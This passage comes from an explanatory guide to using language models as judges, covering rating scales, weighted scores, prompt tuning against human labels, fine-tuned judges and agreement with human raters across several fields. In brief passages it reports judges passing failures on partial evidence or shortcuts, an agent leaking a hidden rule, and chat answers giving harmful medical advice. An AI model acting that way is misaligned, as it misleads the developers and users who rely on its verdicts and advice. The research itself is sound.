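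| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than the 0–100 scale. On MT-Bench, the 0–10 scale did best, though it was usually weak. Each benchmark had 25 items, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

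The human scores also changed with the scale, so a good part of the dip at 0–10 may come from how a few people used that scale rather than from the judges. The six men agreed with one another less on 0–10 than on 0–5 (0.836, compared with 0.904), and their agreement with the judges fell from 0.839 to 0.751. The six women were as consistent on 0–10 as on 0–5, and their agreement with the judges fell only from 0.831 to 0.805.

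The type of item matters far more than the scale. The gap between sentence similarity and chatbot answers is several times larger than any gap between scales. A developer who already has human labels should usually keep the scale those labels use, because a judge's scores don't convert neatly from one scale to another. Li, Zhao and colleagues rescaled each judge's three scores for the same item and found that the intraclass correlation between them averaged 0.96 on moral choices but only 0.74 on MT-Bench.

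Raters and judges in this study could use fractions on every scale, so the result is about the range of the numbers and doesn't show that six whole-number scores are enough.

### Scores weighted by probability

Weighting each possible score $s_i$ by its probability $p_i$, as in *G-Eval*, separates responses that would otherwise tie. Huynh and colleagues also divided by the total probability of the valid scores:

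$$r = \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\, s_i$$

Suppose the judge gives two responses these probabilities, with the remaining 0.10 on text that isn't a score at all:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.22 |
| Second response | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.78 |

Both responses would normally get a 4, but the weighted scores show that the judge leaned toward a 5 for one and a 3 for the other. The division matters because the probabilities of the valid scores add up to only 0.90. Without it, the first response would get 3.80, which is lower for a reason unrelated to its quality.

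Weighted scores don't always match human ratings better. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models* tested two classifier-like judges that return probabilities and write no text. It compared each judge's most likely level with its probability-weighted average level, rounded to a whole number, on seven sets of human-rated items. For TypeSafe's Jev, the weighted version was significantly more accurate on four sets and worse on none. For Perplexity's Decider, it was better on two and worse on two. The prompts for the two versions differed slightly, so the weighting may not explain all of the differences in accuracy.

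### When scores and comparisons contradict each other

A judge may give two responses a 4 each but clearly prefer one when asked to compare them. It may even prefer a response it scored lower than the other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these contradictions occur for answers to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. It counted a contradiction whenever the order of the scores, ties included, differed from the result of the direct comparison.

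| Judge | Whole numbers, 1–5 | Weighted as in *G-Eval* | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

Wang and colleagues argue that a five-point scale discards information because a strong 4 and a weak 4 receive the same score. Their method, TrustJudge, asks for a score out of 100, weights the possible scores by probability, and converts the result back to the original scale. An older weighting method had already achieved most of the improvement.

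Part of the improvement also follows from how a contradiction is defined. Two equal scores count as a contradiction whenever the comparison has a winner, so any method that produces fewer ties has an advantage. More than a fifth of GPT-4o's verdicts still conflicted after the correction. Scoring and comparing are different tasks, and a judge that sees both responses at once can notice a difference it missed when it saw each one alone.

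Comparisons can also contradict each other. The judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. Less often, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 15.2% of groups of five responses contained at least one such inconsistency. The usual procedure runs each comparison in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts differ, which creates many doubtful ties. TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities of "A wins", "B wins" and "tie" over both orders and picks the largest total. This cut the share of inconsistent groups to 4.4%, which is useful for ranking, but the share of comparisons that matched the human-checked answers rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

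Wang and colleagues also found that a judge contradicted itself less with a 100-point scale than with a 5-point one. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the advantage of the 0–5 scale in the study by Li, Zhao and colleagues, which measured agreement with people and used scores that could include fractions. A short scale with probability-weighted scores is a sensible compromise if the model's probabilities are available.

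### Reasons before the verdict

Many prompts include an instruction to explain the score. The explanation should come before the score, because a language model writes its output in order and reasons written after the score can't affect it.

Older judges clearly did better when asked to explain their verdicts. *CLEV* (2025) tested judges on free-form answers to factual questions. Asking for a "true" or "false" verdict without an explanation lowered kappa with human labels from 0.95 to 0.72, and 13% of the verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the evaluation.

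The benefit of asking for an explanation is less certain for stronger models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether judges' scores were consistent with their own comparisons. On easy items, most judges became less consistent when they had to answer without an explanation. On hard items, weaker models such as Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, but a few of the strongest, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed the same or improved slightly. Raising the reasoning effort of current judges also did not change the main conclusions of the *Decision Models* study.

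Training a model to reason doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. Wang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning version's scores contradicted its comparisons 59% of the time, about twice as often as the original's. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged the model's ability to judge.

Explanations also make probability-weighted scores less informative. Once the judge has written "so this answer deserves a 4", nearly all the probability will usually be on 4, even if it was spread over several scores before the explanation. A developer who wants both explanations and more informative scores can average the scores from several runs, as *G-Eval* in effect did with GPT-4. A short explanation still lets a person see which criterion the judge appeared to apply, although the stated reasons may not be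 what produced the score.

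## How is a judge fitted to human labels?

Even a carefully written rubric is only the developers' guess at what their raters want. To fit a judge, the developers adjust the rubric, the prompt or the model until the verdicts match human labels, then check the result on labels they have not used. For the online shop, the procedure might be:

1. Collect about 300 of the bot's answers, including many likely failures.
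2. Have two people label every answer separately and write a reason for each failure.
3. Discuss the answers they disagree on, settle the rubric, and relabel every answer that a change in the rubric affects.
4. Set aside 100 answers that play no part in tuning.
5. Run the judge on the other 200 and read every answer on which it disagrees with the raters.
6. Change one thing, run the judge again, and keep the change if the improvement is too large to be luck.
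7. When further changes stop helping, run the judge once on the 100 unseen answers and report that result.

### Choosing and labeling the sample

A random sample usually contains few bad answers. To find more, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) used a draft judge in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, a study of how faithfully models turn lists of facts into sentences. They scored the sentences with a draft prompt, then drew 540 of them, balanced across draft scores, models and languages. They labeled these themselves without seeing the scores or the models' names. This method doesn't help find failures that the draft judge misses, so part of the sample should still be random.

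If two people label each response, the judge's agreement with a person can be compared with the agreement between people. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behavior, six people labeled 30 responses each, giving each of 90 responses two human labels. Kappa was 0.76 between two people and 0.71 between a person and the judge. With so few responses, the difference could easily be due to chance.

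A judge can reach the same verdict as a human rater for the wrong reason, and comparing their written reasons can reveal this. Suppose the rater fails the answer "60 days" because the deadline is wrong, and the judge fails it because it is short. The judge might then pass a longer answer with the same wrong deadline. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a tuning method that checks for this. When the judge and the rater both fail an item, a second model compares their reasons, and a mismatch counts as an error to fix.

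Answers to the same question should go into the same part of the split. Otherwise the developers may write a rule for one answer about the headphones and then test it on another, which isn't an independent test. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim split their datasets by article or conversation so that no source text appeared in both parts.

### Reading the disagreements

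A good first step is to count how often the judge gave each verdict for each human label. *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LinkedIn, where GPT-4o used five labels to judge whether an assistant had used the right tools to search its memory. The first prompt had a kappa of only 0.20 because the judge gave the most common label to many responses that should have had a rarer one. Four rewrites, each clarifying the two labels that the judge confused most, raised kappa to 0.34, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. These figures come from the best of five attempts and were measured on the tuning data.

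A disagreement can also come from the human labels. In another LinkedIn task, the raters had passed several job locations that made no sense, such as "commutable distance to US/EMEA" (EMEA covers Europe, the Middle East and Africa). The developers then have to decide whether to change the labels or the written rule.

A judge can also reason correctly and return the wrong verdict. Han and Kim tested a criterion that required a response *not* to ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a response failed because it asked such questions, then marked the criterion as met. Rewording the criterion so that the meaning of "yes" is obvious would probably help more than a longer explanation.

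If the developers add examples and rewrite a criterion at the same time, they can't tell which change helped. Small gains may also be noise. With about 130 lopsided labels, Lu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of a single kappa at roughly ±0.17. GPT-4o also changed some borderline verdicts between identical runs, even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, so it is worth running each version of the prompt several times.

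### Why the tuning score is too high

Suppose the shop tries 20 prompts that would all agree with the raters on 80% of new answers. Their scores on 100 tuning answers would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best score would be about 87%. The shop would pick that prompt and report 87%, although it is no better than the others. Real prompts share many errors, which makes this effect smaller, but the developers also add rules that fit only particular tuning answers, which inflates the score further.

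Kochelka and colleagues tuned a prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on their 540 labeled sentences, then tested the finished prompt with other judges and on 108 unseen sentences. The table gives weighted kappa with the human labels.

| Judge | Tuning part | Unseen part |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.700 | 0.750 |
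| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 |

Only DeepSeek, the judge whose errors had guided the tuning, got much worse. The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. Models given false facts lost 0.177 points on a five-point scale in DeepSeek's scores, but only 0.049 in Kimi's.

Agreement can fall even more with fewer labels. In one of LinkedIn's tasks, Lu and colleagues split 130 labeled items in half. Kappa was 0.820 on the half that stood in for the tuning data and 0.377 on the other.

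The unseen labels give an unbiased measure of agreement only once. A developer who then adjusts the prompt and measures on them again has started tuning on them, and needs new labels.

### When people change their criteria

Step 3 is harder than it sounds, because people often discover what they want only by reading outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals who build products with language models. The participants set up checks for a model that extracted names from 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, and the participants graded outputs as good or bad.

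Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first failed any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Several participants went back to change earlier grades, but one twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades.

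Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". The study was small and the models are now old, but the finding is about people, so better models won't necessarily fix the problem. One participant suggested making everyone look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria.

When a criterion changes, the old labels no longer measure what the developers want. If the shop's raters decide halfway through that an answer must mention return shipping, they have to recheck the answers they already passed. Otherwise the judge will seem to make errors when it applies the new rule correctly.

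Relabeling can also inflate agreement. If the raters reconsider only the answers on which the judge disagreed with them, each label they change brings them closer to the judge. It is fairer to have someone who hasn't seen the judge's verdicts relabel every answer the revised criterion applies to. This includes the 100 unseen answers, which need labels under the final rubric before the judge runs on them.

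### Graded examples and prompt search

The simplest way to use the labels is to put a few graded answers in the judge's prompt. These examples should come from the tuning part of the labels and include both passes and failures. If four of five examples are passes, the judge may be biased toward passing answers.

Fitting a judge's prompt to human labels takes few labeled samples, but testing the result properly still takes many. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt drew on 20 labeled samples. Its average closeness to human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Only 10 samples remained for evaluation, too few to show that the gain was real.

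Developers can also automate the cycle of reading errors and rewriting the prompt. In *SPEAR*, GPT-5.4 edits the prompt of a GPT-4o judge. It writes short programs to find patterns in the judge's errors, rewrites the prompt and measures agreement again. If agreement falls, the system restores the best earlier version. Lu and colleagues compared SPEAR with two existing search methods, GEPA and TextGrad, over seven runs each. On the job-location task, average kappa was 0.483 with SPEAR, 0.260 with GEPA and 0.159 with TextGrad. On a task about unsound inferences, it was 0.900, 0.873 and 0.640, in the same order.

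These figures come from the labels that guided the search, so they are probably too high. In the test with two halves, SPEAR's kappa fell to 0.377 on the unseen half, while GEPA scored 0.691. SPEAR did better than GEPA on the unseen half in the other two tasks. The editor also has to be a strong model, since the method failed almost completely when GPT-4o did the rewriting.

A person can read a prompt found by search and remove any rule that makes no sense, which is much harder to do with a judge trained on the labels.

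### Fine-tuning a judge

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its prompt. It usually takes far more labels, but the model can learn habits that raters never wrote down. Gemini 3 Flash, given five graded examples, matched 80.7% of the teaching assistants' verdicts on the chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used to test Autorubric. In an earlier study, RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, reached 86.8% after training on graded answers to the same exam questions.

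In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) tested a light form of fine-tuning called soft prompt tuning. It leaves the model unchanged and learns 32 "virtual tokens", lists of numbers placed before the written prompt. They trained on 9,615 responses from shopping chatbots and tested on another 1,941. Three people had rated each response from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization.

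Tuning improved all four Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3 models on all three qualities. The tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. But the GPT models received only a short rubric, with no examples or training, so the comparison doesn't show how well they could have done with the same labels.

A better prompt alone achieved much of the improvement in toxicity ratings that tuning did. With the short rubric, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.539, partly because it reversed the scale. Giving it the human raters' guidelines raised alpha to 0.644. Tuning it with the short rubric gave an average alpha of 0.752. This is a reason to try the raters' guidelines before training a model.

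Fine-tuned judges may not transfer well. On ToxiGen, a set of short texts from outside online shopping, the best tuned judge had an alpha of 0.619 for toxicity, and the next best had 0.410. Changing the criteria is also more awkward, because developers need to get new labels and retrain the judge instead of editing a sentence.

Even a near-perfect score on unseen labels may come from a shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) fine-tuned two small Qwen models to find the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong. The models found it in 5.5% and 51.4% of the records before training, and in at least 310 of 311 unseen records afterwards. When the researchers altered the records but left the faulty step the same, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. Before training, the larger model had lost only 4.5 points from the same change. The unseen records came from the same source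 as the training records, so a shortcut learned in training also worked on them. Developers should also test a fine-tuned judge on altered items whose correct label they know.

### Training a judge to reason

Some developers use no human labels when they train a judge to reason before giving its verdict. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, used 22,000 artificial pairs of responses, 17,000 to ordinary chat requests and 5,000 to math problems. For chat requests, a model produced the worse response by distorting the request and answering the distorted version. For math problems, the worse response was one with a wrong final answer. The better response in each pair was therefore known, and reinforcement learning rewarded the judge for choosing it after writing out its reasoning.

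The table compares the J1 judges with the Llama models they started from. The first two rows use pairs with checkable answers, and the last two rows use people's votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Test and model size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, 8B | 54.7% | 59.2% |
| Correctness, 70B | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| Human preference, 8B | 56.4% | 60.3% |
| Human preference, 70B | 65.9% | 66.3% |

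The larger judge became clearly better at recognizing correct answers but hardly better at predicting what people prefer, which makes sense because the training pairs contained no human preferences. Accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, rose from 85.4% to 93.3%, but the latter figure may be slightly inflated because Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of the judge to keep.

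Training also reduced the effect of response order. The small Llama changed its verdict on 44.1% of the correctness pairs when the two responses swapped places. A version of J1 rewarded only when it was right in both orders changed its verdict on 28.7%. Such a judge could be a good starting point for the shop, but it would still need fitting to the shop's own labels.

### Reproducing the spread of human ratings

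Most methods fit the judge to one label per response, such as the majority vote. Suppose five raters give an answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. One judge assigns a probability of 0.98 to a 4 and 0.01 each to a 3 and a 5. Another assigns 0.50 to a 4 and 0.25 to each of the others. Both judges' most likely rating matches the majority, but only the second judge's probabilities show that people disagree.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, train a judge to reproduce the whole spread. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

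$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose score $i$ and $q_i$ is the judge's probability for it. The divergence is 0.90 for the first judge and 0.02 for the second, and a perfect match would give 0. Training mainly reduces this number, with a smaller reward for matching the most common label. Because a handful of ratings is only a rough estimate of what people in general think, the method also shifts the human shares slightly during training, in whichever direction makes the judge's mismatch worst.

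The results below are for Qwen2.5 7B. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most likely label matched the most common human label.

| Training | Summaries: divergence | Accuracy | MT-Bench: divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 22.7% | 3.36 | 62.0% |
| Most common label | 0.74 | 45.8% | 0.83 | 63.0% |
| Spread of labels | 0.52 | 46.6% | 0.68 | 63.6% |

Training on the spread of people's ratings brought the judge's probabilities closer to those ratings but barely changed which label it chose. This training is therefore most useful to developers who need to know which responses people would disagree about, perhaps to send those to a human.

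The data limit what the method can learn. Chen and colleagues note that most datasets have just one label per item. Some MT-Bench comparisons also have only one human vote, so there is no spread to reproduce. The summaries have ratings from both experts and crowdworkers, but Narayanan's results suggest that these groups were rating different things, so a judge trained on the mixture may learn a spread that matches neither group.

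### Can the judges replace the labels?

Human labels are expensive, but comparing several judges with one another can help to rule out bad ones without them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They found that some of the coach's responses were cut off, and that one judge reported invented facts in responses where no other judge did. Because judges can share a mistake, the researchers plan to finish by having experts grade responses independently, but they have not yet done so.

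If judges disagree about a clause in a rubric, the clause may be ambiguous. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether rewriting such clauses would bring the judges' ratings closer to people's ratings as well as to each other's. Five judges (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) rated news summaries, medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark and replies from the USR dialogue dataset, using 129,770 requests in total.

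An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into clauses. The five judges applied the clauses to a fifth of the data, and the researchers selected the ones the judges disagreed on most, up to half of the clauses for each quality. The editor rewrote each selected clause once, using the items the judges had disagreed on and the judges' explanations. When possible, it added examples on which all five judges had agreed. The researchers used human labels only in the final evaluation, on the rest of the data.

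The editor rewrote the 23 selected clauses and, as a control, applied the same procedure to 23 clauses chosen at random from the rest. Any benefit that came just from rewriting clauses or adding examples should appear in the control too.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges | Compared with random clauses | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
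| Medical conversations | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns of figures are differences in Krippendorff's alpha. The last column uses Kendall's tau for summaries, F1 for medical conversations and Spearman correlation for dialogue.

On the summaries, choosing the contested clauses to rewrite clearly made the judges agree more with each other (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092), and rewriting random clauses did not. Agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The interval (−0.037 to 0.021) is consistent with a small gain or loss but not with a large improvement.

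On the other two datasets, no change met the standard Han and Kim set in advance. For medical conversations, the rewritten clauses affected only 15% of the test items, which would have diluted any benefit. Agreement with physicians fell by 0.023, which was not significant after correction for the nine planned comparisons.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting the random ones, but none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The experiment used only one editor, from the same model family as three of the judges, and rewrote each clause only once, so another version of the method might do better.

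This is probably because an ambiguous clause has several reasonable readings, and the editor can choose one without knowing which the raters meant. Han and Kim therefore suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. If the shop's judges disagree about whether "shipping charges may apply" addresses the cost of return shipping, the developers know which criterion to clarify, but they still have to ask their raters whether that answer should pass.

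## How closely do current judges agree with human raters?

On chat preferences and clear yes-or-no criteria, the best current judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Evidence from expert fields is more limited and more mixed. Figures from different studies are hard to compare, because the same judge on the same benchmark can have a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51.

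### Chat preferences

Those two figures come from Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers, along with experts' votes. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, labeled for which response is correct rather than which one people like. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The researchers turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models that have it, so some of these judges may do better in normal use.

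On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with a raw agreement of 84.9%. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between these figures to chance agreement, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Even with only two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. For chance alone to reduce kappa to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be about 69%, which would require the judge and the human raters to favor the same position and each choose it about 81% of the time.

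Ties are the likelier cause, because only the kappa seems to include them. If the three labels (A, B and tie) are equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement on all comparisons. That is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 when they counted ties. The unexplained gap nearly disappears on RewardBench, where every pair has a winner. Gemini's raw agreement there is 95.6%, which would give a kappa of 0.91 with balanced labels, and the reported kappa is 0.898.

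Much of the disagreement behind Gemini's kappa of 0.511 is probably about which answers are equally good, so the figure doesn't show that Gemini is bad at finding the better answer when people see a clear winner. People also disagree about which answers are tied. With ties counted, the agreement between human raters in the 2023 study corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. The two studies used somewhat different sets of votes, but Gemini seems to match a human vote at least as often as another person does.

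### Preferences and correctness

A judge's rank depends heavily on the benchmark. The table gives kappa for eight of the 21 judges, with each judge's rank in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
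| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.435 (15) | 0.653 (7) | 0.873 (6) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

Some of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, the judges ranked 6th to 17th have kappas within 0.031 of each other, which is about the margin of error for a single kappa on that many comparisons. JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.271 to 0.875.

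But the benchmarks also measure different abilities. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but hardly changed on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). The newer models were much better at recognizing a correct answer, but not at predicting which answer people would prefer. This would be expected if disagreement among people limits how high kappa can go on MT-Bench.

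Llama 3.3 70B shows the risk of relying on a single benchmark. It looks like a strong judge on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it picked the correct response only 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do badly on questions they can't answer themselves. JudgeBench is therefore a better guide than MT-Bench for a developer who needs a judge for math explanations.

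### Single criteria on agents' work

Many developers now use a judge to check an AI agent's work against one criterion at a time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark that tests how reliable these checks are. Each of its 2,458 items contains a piece of work, one criterion and a human label for whether the work meets that criterion. In 1,615 items, the work is a research report, with an average length of about 7,100 tokens. In the other 843, it is a record of a coding agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, with an average length of about 49,400 tokens.

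Hired annotators and the researchers' own annotators independently labeled every item in RuVerBench. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the items (kappa 0.81), and the researchers rechecked the rest to settle the final labels. Before the labeling, the researchers had removed criteria that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information, such as a requirement to use "the most up-to-date information" when the task doesn't fix a date or source. RuVerBench therefore measures how well judges apply clear criteria, and agreement would probably be lower on a typical developer's first draft of a rubric.

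The table shows balanced accuracy (in %) for three of the 18 judges and the median of all 18. Each overall score is the average of the four scores below it.

| Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Median judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research reports, overall** | 94.7 | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90 |
| Format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 94 |
| Numbers and dates | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 | 91 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 87 |
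| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 89 |
| **Coding records, overall** | 86.5 | 89.4 | 85.0 | 79 |
| Requested outcome | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 81 |
| Planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 | 81 |
| Tool use | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 | 76 |
| Rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 76 |

The two groups of human raters, scored against the final labels in the same way, averaged 94.5 on research reports and 90.5 on coding records, so the best judges score about as well as people. The human scores are slightly inflated, though, because the final labels came from the same two groups, and both counted as correct whenever they agreed. On the coding records, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the researchers' own group scored 86.2, with GPT-5.4 between them at 89.4.

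Among the research criteria, judges were best at checking format and worst at checking logic, such as whether a report gives the required chain of reasoning. On the coding records, the typical judge had the most trouble with tool use and with rules set by the system or project. Checking these may require inspecting every tool call in a long record, while evidence that shows whether the agent completed its task is often easier to find. The scores for each kind of coding criterion are rough because only 145 of the 843 coding items were failures.

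Peng and colleagues give a simplified example of a judge missing a failure. A coding agent has a hidden instruction not to reveal secrets from a certain file, and not to mention this rule to the user. When the user asks for a secret key from that file, the agent refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge passes the response because the agent kept the key secret, but the correct label is a fail because the agent revealed the rule.

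The researchers examined verdicts that leading judges got wrong and found two common errors. Sometimes a judge treated partial evidence as fully meeting the criterion. Other times it added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain, such as a particular wording.

Different judges made different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. If the errors came mainly from hard or mislabelled items, the judges should have failed on the same ones more often. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one, so a developer can't assume that a judge that is strict on one task will be strict on another.

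The wording of the prompt also affects strictness, and an instruction that helps one judge can hurt another. Peng and colleagues told six judges to pass a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely. On coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures come from a fifth of the benchmark, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain.

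### Medicine and mental health

In expert fields, the human raters may know things that the judge doesn't, or care about different things. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The experts in each field compared GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to 25 questions, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

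| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |

Guessing would have given 50% agreement, and GPT-4 agreed with the experts much less often than they agreed with one another. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with them by four percentage points. It agreed with lay people much more often than with experts, which again shows that agreement depends on whose ratings the judge is meant to match.

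The written explanations suggest why the experts and GPT-4 disagreed. Both sets of explanations cited clarity, but GPT-4 tended to rate longer, more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted something a client could easily absorb. The experts also objected to harmful advice that GPT-4 didn't flag. One psychologist strongly criticized an answer for suggesting a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a stronger judge won't necessarily account for a psychologist's preference for a short answer when the reader is anxious.

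OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) asked its judge more specific questions. GPT-4.1 checked whether responses to medical conversations met criteria that physicians had agreed on, and HealthBench compared its verdicts with those of individual physicians. GPT-4.1's F1 score, averaged over the two verdicts ("met" and "not met"), was about 0.71. It did better than the average physician on five of seven themes. Physicians often disagreed with each other about the same criteria, so a score of 0.71 is better than it may seem.

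### Law

Agreement is lower in legal evaluations than on RuVerBench, even with detailed criteria. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law. To check the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, three legal experts scored six models' responses to 50 of the questions. The judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of the verdicts on average, with a kappa of 0.59.

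It is hard to tell how good this is without knowing how closely the three experts agreed with one another. The judge's prompt may also have made it stricter than the experts. The judge has to fail a response if the wording is too general or if matching it to the criterion takes several steps of inference, which a lawyer may well make without noticing. For comparison, the judge in *Beyond Case Law* had a kappa of about 0.74 with people on legal questions that had official answers.

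The judge's ranking of the six models had an average Kendall's tau of 0.80 with the rankings of expert lawyers. Its tau with three other judges (GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5) was higher, at 0.97 to 0.99, but the two results aren't fairly comparable. The judges ranked 18 models, whose scores ranged from 6% to 75%, so many pairs were easy to order. The lawyers ranked only six models, two of which were only 0.09 points apart in the judge's scores. With six models, a tau of 0.80 means that the judge and the lawyers disagreed, on average, on one or two of 15 pairs.

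*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested several language models on the qualifying exam for the body that decides public procurement disputes in Poland. In the written part, each model had to draft a legal judgment. GPT-4o graded the drafts using criteria from the official documentation, and its grades often differed from those of the real examining committee, which failed every model.

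Only a few models took the exam, so this is weak evidence about judges in general. The task was also difficult, because 30 of the 100 points depended on whether the draft applied the right legal provisions, and GPT-4o apparently had to check this from memory. A judge with access to the relevant statutes might have done better.

### Essays, biology and agents' logs

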